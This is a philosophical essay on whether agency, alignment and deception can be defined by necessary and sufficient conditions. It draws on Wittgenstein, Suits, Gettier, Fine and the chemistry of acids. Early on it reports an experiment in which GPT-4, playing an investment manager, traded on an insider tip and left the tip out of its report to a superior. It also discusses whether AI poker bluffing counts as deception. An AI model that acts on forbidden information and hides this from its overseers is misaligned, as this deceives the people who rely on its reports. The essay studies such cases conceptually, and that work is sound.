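# Can agency, alignment and deception be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions?

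## What a necessary-and-sufficient definition has to do

A necessary-and-sufficient definition lists features that, together, belong to everything the word applies to and to nothing else. "A triangle is a polygon with three angles" is one, because every triangle has both features and no other shape does. Mathematicians routinely write such definitions, but they are hard to find outside mathematics. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what it would take to define words like "piety" or "knowledge".

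The same argument now bears on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Its researchers rely on the words "agent", "aligned" and "deceptive". Roughly, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, an aligned system is one whose behaviour agrees with what it ought to agree with (such as someone's instructions or interests), and a deceptive system leads others into false beliefs. These rough definitions work for easy cases but not for borderline ones. The borderline cases matter because people use these words to decide which systems to test and which to restrict. It is therefore important to know whether each word has a sharper definition, or whether a feature counts only because some theory or purpose requires it.

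### Three test cases

A household thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. Definitions of agency disagree about whether it is an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses the environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. The thermostat counts as a very simple agent under that definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires more, an "agenthood minimum", which the thermostat fails because it has little beyond a set point. *Agents and Devices* (2018) makes it a borderline case, because describing it as a device that follows a rule (below the set point, start heating) is about as simple as describing it as an agent with a goal (keep the room near the set point).

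*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Suppose someone rebuilds the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would go on switching exactly as before, but its designers, had they known about the change, would have built a different one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes from such cases that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, meaning the prior choices about where the system's boundary runs and what its goal could be. Everyone in this dispute understands how a thermostat works, but they disagree about what would make it an agent.

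Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook AI developed with Carnegie Mellon University, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It sometimes bets on a weak hand as though the hand were strong, and opponents with better cards fold. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) lists this among its examples of AI systems that have learned to deceive. The paper defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and it deliberately doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. The classification matters because the paper also calls for regulators to treat AI systems capable of deception as high risk or worse, which, read literally, would include Pluribus.

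Others describe the same bets differently. A player who bets only on good hands reveals a strong hand with every bet, so a sound strategy has to include some bluffs. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) therefore treats a program's bluffs as a by-product of optimal play, in contrast to psychological manipulation. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* also presents Pluribus's bluffing as strategy and not as lying. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a narrower notion of deception. It studies a different card game, in which players lay cards face down and announce their rank, and it treats deception as a false claim about private information. Pluribus's bluffs would not count as deception in this sense, because a player who bets in poker isn't claiming anything.

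The last case is an assistant that makes a forbidden trade and then denies it. It comes from an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which the language model GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to a fictional superior, although the prompt had not directly told it to lie. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) finds this a less clear case of deception than a poker bet, though many readers will think the opposite. He argues that because the experimenters supplied the role and the objective, the result shows that the model can continue a story in which a character deceives, but not whether the model formed any aim of its own to deceive. He finds poker clearer because the misrepresentation itself improves the expected winnings.

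Whether the assistant is misaligned is a separate question, and nobody can answer it without naming an alignment target, the thing the system should agree with. The assistant broke the rule against insider trading, so it is misaligned if that rule is the target. If the target is the demand for profit, the trade served it and the denial may have too.

### Conditions, extensions and counterexamples

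A condition is necessary for a term if everything the term applies to meets it, and sufficient if the term applies to everything that meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Being born in England is therefore necessary for being a Cockney but not sufficient, while being born on the steps of the church is sufficient but not necessary. Being born within earshot of the bells is both, so it fixes the term's extension, the set of all things the term applies to.

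The standard way to attack such a definition is to find a counterexample. Elgin (2022) points out in *Definition* that if to be F is by definition to be G, then every F must be G and every G must be F, so a single case that is one but not the other refutes the definition. Philosophers gave up defining knowledge as justified true belief after finding justified true beliefs that seemed not to be knowledge.

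Shkolnikov applies the method to deception. He imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit the trade. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. If a pair of coins cannot be deceitful, then trading without admitting it is not sufficient for deceit, even if it looks like deceit in a single run.

A counterexample works only for people who already agree about the case. Most people will agree about the coins, but the thermostat refutes Franklin and Graesser's definition only for readers who are sure that thermostats are not agents, and some readers may be happy to call them simple agents.

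### Extension, necessity and essence

Aristotle wanted more from a definition than the right extension. An Aristotelian definition names a wider class, the genus, and the feature that distinguishes the defined things from the rest of that class, the difference. In "man is a rational animal", animal is the genus and rational is the difference. Protin (2024), in *Modern Definition and Ancient Definition*, writes the definition of a term s as the equation s = td, where t is the nearest genus and d is the difference. He distinguishes this from terms that have exactly the same extension as s but do not break down into a genus and a difference. Such a term does not state what the thing is, and Aristotle called it a "property" of the thing.

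A Venn-style definition makes no claim about what the thing is. It names several sets and identifies the term's extension with their overlap, as in a Venn diagram. "Featherless biped" works like this: humans, more or less, fill the region where the two-legged things overlap with the featherless ones. The ancient objection was a plucked chicken. But suppose someone patches the definition until no chicken and no other actual creature slips through. The extension is now right, and the lack of feathers still explains nothing about human beings. (One can of course read "rational animal" as an overlap of two sets as well. What makes a definition Aristotelian is the claim that goes with it, that the difference belongs to the essence. The grammar is the same either way.)

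A definition can also pick out the right things by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) therefore distinguishes three grades of adequacy. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and adequate in sense if it also gives the word's meaning. The patched "featherless biped" is only extensionally adequate, because some other two-legged, featherless species could have evolved. "Water is H₂O" is intensionally adequate, on the usual view that water could not have been anything else, but it does not give the sense of the everyday word.

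Kit Fine argues in *Essence and Modality* (1994) that the middle grade is not enough for essence, because a feature that a thing could not lack may still not be part of what it is. On standard views about sets, necessarily, if Socrates exists, then the set whose only member is Socrates also exists, and he belongs to it. If essential features were simply the ones a thing must have in order to exist, membership in this set would be essential to Socrates. Yet we can explain what Socrates is without mentioning sets. We cannot explain what the set is without mentioning Socrates, because having him as a member is exactly what makes it the set it is. A test for necessity cannot detect this difference, since Socrates must belong to the set if he exists, and the set must have him as a member if it exists.

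Fine's argument rests on the intuition that Socrates' nature has nothing to do with sets, which an opponent can reject. Fine replies that an account of essence should not rule out by definition a view that people can intelligibly hold, and this view is at least intelligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* reports that analytic metaphysicians, who for decades mostly used "essential" for what a thing must have, now mostly use it for what a thing is. This change in their usage does not show that "agent" or "deceptive" has an essence.

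Another of Fine's examples is closer to the present question because it concerns a general term, like "agent", rather than an individual, like Socrates. Something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man and all triangles are three-sided. This sentence is true in every possible case, but the clause about triangles is irrelevant to what a bachelor is. Anyone could add the same clause to a correct definition of "agent", and no counterexample would expose it. So the search for counterexamples, which is how philosophers and AI researchers mostly test definitions, can show that a proposed essence is wrong but not that it is right.

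A third option, besides essence and bare overlap, is theory-relative importance: a feature may belong in a definition because a given theory uses it to explain or predict something. Philosophers who write about natural kinds, the groupings on which the sciences rely, have developed versions of this idea. Kenton and colleagues single out adaptation because they want to analyse the incentives of AI systems, and they think only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence anything. Shkolnikov judges the definition of Park and colleagues in a similar way, saying that it may work well for classifying risks but be too coarse for someone who wants to know why a model produced a false statement. If importance is relative in this way, two researchers can define deception by different features without either being mistaken about it.

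### Five kinds of definition

Some of the disagreement over the test cases arises because people mean different things by "definition". The easiest way to tell these meanings apart is to ask what would make a definition wrong under each one.

A lexical definition, the kind in a dictionary, reports how people use a word. It fails if readers still can't use the word properly, but two dictionaries can give different information and both succeed. A real definition describes the thing itself. In Locke's example, the name "gold" goes with the idea of a yellow, heavy, malleable body, while the chemist looks for the inner constitution on which those qualities depend. The chemist can get that wrong even if every speaker is satisfied with how the word is used.

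A stipulative definition simply assigns a meaning to a word. For example, the Stanford entry on definitions introduces the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain that raimexes are rational, but we learn nothing about the world from this. An explicative definition, or explication, keeps the uses of an existing word that matter for a particular purpose and stipulates the rest of its meaning.

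An operational definition defines a term by the test that people use to apply it. *Poker Arena* (2026), a set of poker tests for language models, counts any bet, raise or all-in after the first three shared cards as an attempted bluff if the player's equity (roughly, its expected share of the pot) is below 0.35. A computer can check this for every hand in a tournament. *Poker Arena* points out that equity cannot distinguish a planned bluff from a careless bet, so it also uses a second language model to check the player's stated reasoning for signs of intent.

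These differences change which objections are fair. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to purely behavioural definitions because most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. This is a good objection to a definition that reports usage, but it has no force against a stipulation. It has force against an explication only if the explication's purpose requires following that usage.

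### Four questions to ask of a definition

"Can this word be defined?" runs together at least four questions.

The requirement that a correct condition exist can be surprisingly easy to meet. Harvard University's *Lecture 24* (2023), a set of course notes, covers the philosopher Gideon Rosen's objections to the idea that a definition is just a condition which necessarily holds of the same things as the term. One objection uses a list that describes every actual and possible uncle in complete physical detail, with the descriptions joined by "or". If physical facts fix all the facts about living things, then necessarily someone is an uncle if and only if he fits one of the descriptions, but nobody would accept the list as saying what an uncle is. A similar list for "agent" would exist if every possible system were either definitely an agent or definitely not one, though the thermostat gives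 some reason to doubt that.

The condition must be informative and not circular. "An agent is an agent" picks out exactly the right things but doesn't explain what makes them agents. Less obvious circularity is a current concern in AI. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats an older complaint that many definitions of agency depend on further undefined terms such as "action" and "goal". If an action is then defined as whatever an agent does, the definition of agency is circular.

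Even the ban on circles turns out to conflict with other things that philosophers want from real definitions. Write Def(F, G) for "to be F is, by definition, to be G". Elgin sets out five principles:

- If Def(F, G), then whatever is F is G, and the reverse.
- Nothing is its own definition: Def(F, F) is never true.
- Definitions carry over to single cases. If "polygon with three angles" defines triangles in general, it also defines what it is for the road sign on the corner to be one.
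- One may substitute one definition inside another.
- Definition itself has some definition, D.

Suppose Def(F, G) is true. By the last principle and the one about cases, for Def(F, G) to hold is, by definition, for D(F, G) to hold. Since F is by definition G, substitution turns D(F, G) into D(G, G). The first principle then makes D(G, G) true, because Def(F, G) is true. But D(G, G) is also what it takes for Def(G, G) to hold, so G is its own definition, which the second principle forbids. Elgin takes no position on which principle to reject. For someone defining "agent" or "deceptive", the last is probably the easiest to drop, since that work never needs a definition of definition.

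Fine's examples show that a condition can meet the earlier requirements without stating an essence. A regulator who needs to know which systems fall under a rule may only need a condition that picks out the right systems, but a researcher who claims to have found out what deception is needs one that states its essence.

Finally, people have to be able to apply the definition. Applying Kenton and colleagues' condition takes an experiment, or at least a thought experiment, in which someone changes what a system's actions bring about and checks whether the system adapts. Shkolnikov requires the scores a model gave the truthful and the false report before one was chosen at random, and a transcript does not contain those scores.

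A definition can pass some of these tests and fail others. "Water is H₂O" is correct and informative, and it states an essence if any definition does, but for most of history nobody could have used it to tell whether a liquid was water. Any computer can apply the equity threshold of 0.35 in *Poker Arena*, but nobody thinks it states the essence of a bluff.

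## Philosophical arguments over definition by fixed features

The best-known argument against searching for necessary and sufficient conditions concerns the word "game". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has described many uses of language without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this, but answers that the uses have no one thing in common, and he turns to games to explain how that can be.

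### Wittgenstein on games

Wittgenstein asks his readers to look at whether all games have something in common, rather than assume they must because they are all called "games". Board games and card games are similar in many ways, but some features common to board games are missing from card games, and more are missing from ball games. He doubts that all games are amusing, and asks us to compare chess with noughts and crosses. Not all games involve competition, since people play patience alone. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring o' roses, in which children sing and dance in a circle, is amusing but has little else in common with chess.

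He finds instead a network of overlapping similarities, which he calls "family resemblances". Members of a family may resemble each other in build, eye colour or gait, even if no single trait is common to all of them. He also compares the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs through its whole length.

So far the argument covers only a few features, each missing from at least one game. It doesn't follow that every feature is missing from at least one. The rest of the argument, about how people use the word "game", is harder to answer.

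Wittgenstein points out that nobody has drawn a boundary around what counts as a game, and that this never troubled anyone who used the word. We explain the word by describing some games and adding that these and similar things are games. He denies that the examples are a second-best way of conveying a definition that we know but can't state. Suppose you ask someone to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. You can truthfully say you didn't mean that sort of game, even if you never thought of dice when you asked. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction when you point as you say it.

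Wittgenstein allows that we can define "game" for a special purpose, just as we can fix one pace at 75 centimetres. But people could measure things in paces before anyone fixed the length, and he concludes that the everyday word "game" also works without a sharp definition. On his view, a sharp definition would add a boundary that the everyday word doesn't have.

### Suits's definition of playing a game

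The philosopher Bernard Suits thought he could define a game. In *What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967), he reached his definition by proposing conditions and then raising objections to them. He began with the idea that players deliberately choose inefficient means. A golfer, for example, uses a club to get a ball into a hole, although a hand would do it better. He then objected that if the golfer's aim is to get the ball in with a club in as few strokes as possible, she pursues it as efficiently as anybody at work.

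Suits gives counterexamples to two proposals about what distinguishes games from other activities. The first proposal is that a game's aim has rules built into it, so that a golfer who cheats hasn't won. But a man who wants to prevent a murder without killing the murderer also has an aim with a rule built into it, and he isn't playing a game. The second proposal is that a game's rules are never the most important thing in a player's life. Suits imagines a racing driver who runs over a child because swerving off the track would disqualify him. The driver's priorities are monstrous, but he is still playing a game.

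Suits settled on the reason for accepting the limits. The rescuer refuses to kill because he thinks killing is wrong, whereas a high jumper does without a ladder because with a ladder there would be no high jump. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, lists four elements that are meant to be jointly necessary and sufficient for playing a game:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line first;
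- the use of only those means that the rules permit;
- rules that prohibit more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones;
- the players' acceptance of those rules just because the rules make the activity possible, which he calls the lusory attitude, from the Latin for "game".

His short version is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Wittgenstein hadn't checked for anything like this. Suits later remarked, in a passage Juul quotes in *Ring a Ring o' Roses as a Game*, that Wittgenstein's look at games was "fleeting" because he had already decided that they were indefinable. This criticism of his survey seems fair. Chess and the high jump have very little in common on the surface, and one finds their shared structure only by asking why the players accept rules that make their goal harder to reach.

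Suits's definition, however, doesn't match the ordinary use of the word "game". Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, defends Suits but admits that the definition includes mountain climbing, which people don't normally call a game, and leaves out ring-a-ring o' roses, which they do. Suits argues, through the main character of *The Grasshopper* (1978), that ring-a-ring o' roses is no more a game than *Swan Lake* is. But ring-a-ring o' roses was one of Wittgenstein's examples of a game, and if Suits can exclude the examples that don't fit his definition, it is not surprising that the rest have something in common.

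Hurka excludes it because he thinks the definition explains why we admire people who are good at games. The goal of a game is trivial in itself, so we must be admiring the achievement of something difficult. On this account, golf belongs with mountain climbing, but dancing in a circle doesn't. That is a good reason for a philosopher who studies achievement, but it wouldn't be useful to a historian of childhood.

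*A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'* adds the example of catch, and argues that two people who throw a ball back and forth are playing a game but follow no rules. One could write down rules, such as "throw the ball so that the other person can catch it", but these would only describe what the players do anyway. A defender of Suits might answer that walking over and handing over the ball would be more efficient, and that players of catch refuse to do it. It is hard to tell whether that refusal amounts to a rule.

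The claim that players must have the lusory attitude, accepting the rules because they make the game possible, also faces a counterexample. In *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, Reiland takes it from the television series *Squid Game*, in which organisers make people in debt play children's games and shoot the losers. The contestants really are playing, but they accept the rules in order to stay alive. Reiland concludes that players needn't have the lusory attitude, as long as someone, such as the organiser, puts the rules in force because they make the game possible.

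Reiland's version handles some other cases well. A driver who keeps to the speed limit accepts a rule against a more efficient way of getting home, but the authorities made that rule for safety and not to create a new activity, so driving doesn't count as a game. A closed-book exam does count as one under his conditions. Reiland accepts this, and suggests that exams seem unlike golf because a teacher always has to impose the rules. He also discusses a harder case, in which a gunman forces someone to clean a car with a toothbrush. This seems to meet all of the revised conditions, but Reiland agrees that it isn't a game and suggests that it lacks winning or losing. Adding that condition would exclude a child throwing a ball at a wall, which was Wittgenstein's example of a game without winners or losers.

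*On the Concept of a Game* (2011) concludes that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. That looks right if the conditions are meant to describe how people use the word "game". Suits did show that very different games share an interesting structure, which Wittgenstein's survey did not reveal. But Wittgenstein can accept this, because he allowed people to draw boundaries for special purposes. *A critique* likewise says that he opposed only the view that every definition must state an essence.

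### The record of failure

Another argument is that philosophers have tried to define many words and have mostly failed, so there are probably no definitions to find. The usual example is "knowledge". *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, which is that someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

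*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes a man, Smith, who has applied for a job. The company's president has told him that another man, Jones, will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket.

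Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the definition of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none has won wide acceptance and that some epistemologists now reject the assumption that knowledge can be analysed at all. If capable people have failed for decades to define one common word, there is little reason to expect more success with "agent".

Failing to find a definition of knowledge doesn't show that none exists. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem has no solution of a certain kind, but nobody has such a proof for knowledge. The failures are still evidence that no definition exists. The more likely the searches were to find one if it existed, the stronger that evidence is. How strong it is in this case is debatable, for several reasons.

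The search for a definition of knowledge was shorter than people often suppose. The Stanford entry calls it "something of a convenient fiction" that philosophers accepted the traditional definition for most of history, and most attempts to improve on it date from the late twentieth century. The record of attempted definitions is also a biased sample, because philosophers spend little time on words like "bachelor" that are easy to define. And a counterexample refutes a definition only if the verdict on it is right. Most philosophers accept Gettier's verdict, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier problems* (2016) notes that a small and increasing number don't share the usual view of such cases.

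A failed definition can also contain useful necessary conditions. Gettier's case shows that truth, belief and justification are not jointly sufficient for knowledge, but it doesn't show that any of them is unnecessary. We can still say that nobody knows a falsehood. Similarly, someone who tests AI systems could use a necessary condition for deception to rule out cases that don't meet it, even if nobody ever found a sufficient condition.

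### Why a list of instances is not enough

In one sense, it is easy to define almost anything by listing the alternatives and joining them with "or", as in the long list of possible uncles. Wittgenstein considers a similar proposal for games, that what they have in common is having at least one of the features on a list. He calls this playing with words. He says one might as well claim that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of the fibres.

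In *Against Family Resemblance*, McGinn turns the complaint against Wittgenstein, arguing that having the eyes of a certain family, or the nose, or the gait, and so on, is itself just an "uninteresting disjunction". If looking like someone who looks like Winston Churchill is enough for membership, then certain breeds of dog and even some clouds will be members. Resemblance alone is too common, so anyone who relies on it has to say which resemblances matter and how many a thing needs.

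A good definition can contain the word "or", as in "A parent is a mother or a father." But a list of every game anyone has ever played doesn't settle whether to add something invented tomorrow. If we use some other test to decide, that test is the definition we wanted. A list of all possible games would include any new game, but nobody could write it without already being able to tell games from other things.

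So we should require a definition to sort cases that its author had not considered. It should also not be circular, which rules out defining games as board games, card games, ball games and so on, since each item uses the word "game". Suits's definition meets both demands, so people can argue about whether it misclassifies exams, which they could not do with a list of games.

### Five criteria out of nine

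Under a cluster definition, something qualifies if it has enough of the features on a list, and no single feature is required. Psychiatrists define borderline personality disorder this way. The diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria, including unstable relationships, impulsive behaviour and chronic feelings of emptiness.

Since a person either meets or doesn't meet each criterion, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. There are 126 ways of meeting exactly five criteria, 84 ways of meeting six, 36 of meeting seven, 9 of meeting eight and 1 of meeting all nine. So 256 patterns, half of the total, qualify for the diagnosis.

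Two patients who meet five criteria each must share at least one, because there are only nine criteria, but they may share no more than that. One patient may meet criteria 1 to 5 and another 5 to 9. A third person who meets only criteria 1 to 4 doesn't qualify for the diagnosis, although he shares four criteria with the first patient. A patient can therefore share far more criteria with someone who doesn't have the diagnosis than with another patient.

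A diagnostic rule that requires at least five of nine criteria is a necessary and sufficient condition, since a person qualifies if and only if they meet at least five. It may look like a case of family resemblance, where no such condition exists, because no single criterion is necessary. A person can lack any one of them and still meet five of the other eight. The rule is also more than a trivial list of known cases, because a psychiatrist can apply it to a new patient.

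Even if no feature were common to all agents, agency could still have necessary and sufficient conditions. The lack of a common feature would only rule out defining agency by a set of features that every agent must have. People often confuse having no common feature with having no necessary and sufficient conditions.

Defining "game" in the same way would require a list of features and a threshold, and ordinary speakers haven't chosen a threshold. Wittgenstein makes this point about the name "Moses". A speaker may use it for whoever did most of what the biblical stories tell about him, but Wittgenstein doubts that the speaker has ever decided how many of the stories could be false before we had to say that there was no Moses. The psychiatric rule has a threshold because people picked one. Had they picked four, 382 patterns would qualify, and had they picked six, only 130. We can't tell from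 these counts which threshold is right, or whether some common cause makes the nine criteria occur together.

### Vague words and sharp definitions

Although the number five is exact, the criteria are vague, since it is unclear how unstable relationships have to be. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, about which people may disagree even when they know all the relevant facts. Wallis, in *Concepts, Language, Meanings, and Definitions*, gives the example of whether a squash is a fruit.

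A vague word can still have a correct definition. "Bachelor" is vague because it is unclear at what age a boy becomes a man, but "unmarried man" is vague in the same way, so the two can match even in borderline cases. A vague word cannot match a perfectly sharp condition, however, because the sharp condition decides the borderline cases that people's earlier use of the word left open.

Wittgenstein compares defining a vague concept to making a sharp drawing of a blurred picture. If the picture contains a blurred red rectangle, we can draw a sharp one, but several slightly different rectangles would do equally well. If the colours merge without an outline, we might as well draw a circle or a heart. He thinks people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in the second position.

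"Agent" seems closer to the blurred rectangle. A good definition has to count people as agents and exclude stones, but two good definitions can disagree about the thermostat. Ordinary usage won't decide between them, because it is unsettled in the cases where they differ. "Aligned" may be closer to the merged colours as long as it means agreement with whatever a system ought to agree with. Once someone names a particular alignment target, such as a user's instructions, there is an outline to draw, though its edges may still be blurred.

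### Yudkowsky on arguing from definitions

In his series of posts *A Human's Guide to Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety and reasoning, attacks a different habit, which is trying to settle a question by saying that something is true "by definition". In *Extensions and Intensions*, one of the posts, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that definitions outside mathematics are usually "treasure maps, not treasure". He says a word can be explained with other words, as a dictionary does, or by pointing to examples, but neither conveys the whole concept. Someone shown a tiger may think the word means "yellow thing", and someone told "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may imagine a giant hornet.

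In his view, the concept itself is a pattern in the brain that recognises tigers, mostly without our deliberate control. He infers that people can't really define a word any way they like, because their brains will go on applying the old test and drawing the old conclusions even after they announce a new definition. Suppose a researcher defines "agent" broadly enough to include thermostats, and then says that a thermostat, being an agent, must want the room to be warm. Her definition allows her to call the thermostat an agent, but it gives her no reason to believe anything about what thermostats want.

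One reader objected in the comments that a definition should let anyone sort every possible thing into "yes" and "no" exactly as the speaker would, and that anything less isn't a definition. Very few dictionary entries would meet that standard, so it is too high for everyday words. The objection is partly right, though, because a written rule can replace intuitive sorting, at least among people who have a reason to follow it. For example, a psychiatrist who counts criteria may diagnose a patient who doesn't strike her as typical of the disorder, because she has agreed to follow the count and not her impression. Psychologists have studied how far intuitive sorting departs from fixed features through experiments on typicality, the degree to which people find something a good example of its category.

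This doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's warning about "by definition". If we define deception as requiring intent, then by definition a program without intentions does not deceive, even if its users have acquired exactly the same false beliefs as they would have from a program that intended to mislead them.

### What general arguments can settle

An argument about words in general can show that certain inferences about a particular word are mistaken. For example, we can't infer that all deceptive systems share a feature just because we call them all "deceptive", or that the word has no definition just because nobody has found one. Whether "deceptive" has a definition depends on facts about deception and about what people want the word for, and Wittgenstein's example of games and Gettier's example of the coins provide no evidence about either.

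*On the Concept of a Game* quotes Hurka, who thinks people may deny that a subject has a unifying theory only after seriously trying to find one. He accuses Wittgenstein of laziness for not trying. The accusation is harsh, since so much of Wittgenstein's argument is about use rather than games, but the standard is reasonable. It applies equally to people who are confident that a definition exists, who have to write one down and let others look for counterexamples.

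## Features that matter because a theory uses them

Chemists have defined "acid" in several ways, and the definitions cover different sets of substances. Before modern chemistry, people recognised acids by their behaviour. Most acids tasted sour, corroded other materials, turned blue litmus paper red and formed salts with bases. Chemists then looked for an ingredient that would explain this behaviour. Antoine Lavoisier thought it was oxygen, whose name means "acid generator", and Humphry Davy later thought it was hydrogen.

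### Three definitions of an acid

Modern definitions instead classify substances by what they do in a reaction. Thyssen (2023), in *Are Acids Natural Kinds?*, discusses three of them:

- Svante Arrhenius defined an acid as a substance that raises the concentration of hydrogen ions in water.
- Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry, who published separately in 1923, defined it as a substance that donates protons, a proton being a hydrogen atom without its electron. This definition doesn't mention water.
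- Gilbert Lewis, in the same year, defined it as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons.

Boron trifluoride is an acid by Lewis's definition but not by Brønsted's. Its boron atom is short of electrons, so when it reacts with ammonia, it shares a spare pair of electrons from the nitrogen atom. But boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it has no proton to donate. Chemists using either definition can describe this reaction in the same way, so another experiment on boron trifluoride wouldn't tell them whether to call it an acid.

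Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Ian Hacking concluded that Brønsted–Lowry acids and Lewis acids are two natural kinds. Hasok Chang thinks that neither class contains the other, because hydrochloric acid (HCl) isn't an acid by Lewis's definition. Its hydrogen atom already has a full shell of electrons, and has room for another pair only after it leaves the chlorine as a bare proton. Thyssen replies, following the chemist William Luder, that the molecule gives up its proton and accepts electrons in a single step. On this view, HCl and every other Brønsted acid are acids by both definitions. Thyssen also proposes that all acids share a microscopic feature, an empty low-energy orbital (roughly, a vacant place for electrons).

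If Thyssen is right, the Brønsted acids are a subset of the Lewis acids, but this doesn't settle which class should be called "acids". Lewis's definition covers more reactions. However, according to Scerri's *Hasok Chang on the Nature of Acids* (2022), Chang complains that a pH meter can't measure how acidic a Lewis acid is. A chemist who relies on pH meters therefore has a reason to prefer the narrower class. Donating protons is necessary and sufficient for being an acid in Brønsted's theory, and accepting electron pairs is necessary and sufficient in Lewis's. Each feature matters in its theory because chemists use it to explain reactions.

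### Locke, Kripke and Putnam on real essence

According to Locke, nature makes things similar or different, but people decide which features matter when they divide things into kinds. He described this division as "the workmanship of the understanding". In his example of gold, he called the observable qualities that go with the name its nominal essence, and the inner constitution behind them its real essence. He thought that people couldn't know real essences and had to classify things by nominal ones.

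Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, points out that this causes trouble for ordinary predictions. Suppose every piece of gold so far has dissolved in a certain mixture of acids. We have reason to expect the same of the next piece only if we have reason to think its inner constitution is similar. If someone chose the defining qualities of gold arbitrarily, finding them in a new piece gives us no such reason. Locke saw the difficulty and suggested that people who study nature should define substances by qualities they constantly observe together. Boyd takes this as an early admission that the world makes some definitions better than others.

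In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that science had discovered real essences. To be gold is to have atoms with 79 protons, and to be water is to consist of H₂O. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Most readers agree that this liquid isn't water. Putnam thought this was because people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them, even if they don't know what makes it the same. On this account, people had to discover the necessary and sufficient condition for being water, and every speaker could have been wrong about it.

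In *Kinds, essences, powers*, Mumford (2005) accepts Nathan Salmon's objection that we cannot validly draw a conclusion about essence from the way a word refers. We can agree that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as our samples and still ask why being the same liquid should be a matter of molecular structure.

Hydrochloric, sulphuric and nitric acid all donate protons and, if Thyssen is right, all accept electron pairs. If we point to samples of them and say that an acid is anything of the same kind, we haven't chosen between Brønsted's definition, which uses the first feature, and Lewis's, which uses the second. Putnam took donating protons to be the essential nature of acids, and Thyssen remarks that he apparently didn't know of Lewis's definition. If we point to people and cats and say that an agent is anything of the same kind, we have many more features to choose from.

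### Clusters and core properties

Boyd thinks a cluster definition can also describe a natural kind, if something causes the features to occur together. Biological species are the standard example. Tigers tend to have stripes, sharp teeth and a certain size because they descend from tigers and breed with tigers, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The psychiatric rule of five criteria out of nine doesn't depend on any such cause. But if one process usually produced the nine symptoms, psychiatrists could look for that process directly. They might find it in some patients who have only four of the symptoms, but not in some who have six.

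Hacking had objected that "people in concert", not nature, put things together in classes based on family resemblance. Boyd replies that when a class is important for prediction or explanation, people have to discover its definition rather than simply decide on it, and they may have to revise it. He adds that researchers depend on theories even to judge which similarities are relevant. So in Boyd's account, a feature can belong in a definition because a theory uses it, but the definition can still be wrong because the theory might be wrong.

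Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, accept that kinds are complicated but argue that core properties typically unify them. They take a kind's essential property to be the one that explains its other properties. For example, gold's 79 protons help explain its colour, density and melting point, while its colour doesn't explain its density. This account fits Fine's examples well, because belonging to a set explains nothing else about Socrates, and the number of sides a triangle has explains nothing about bachelors.

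The core property can lie outside the thing. Nanay, in *Three Ways of Resisting Essentialism about Natural Kinds*, notes that an easy argument against essences in biology is that biological properties are historical and depend on a thing's relations to other things. This argument works only against people who think essences must be internal and unchanging. Godman, in *Scientific Realism with Historical Essences*, defends historical essences for species.

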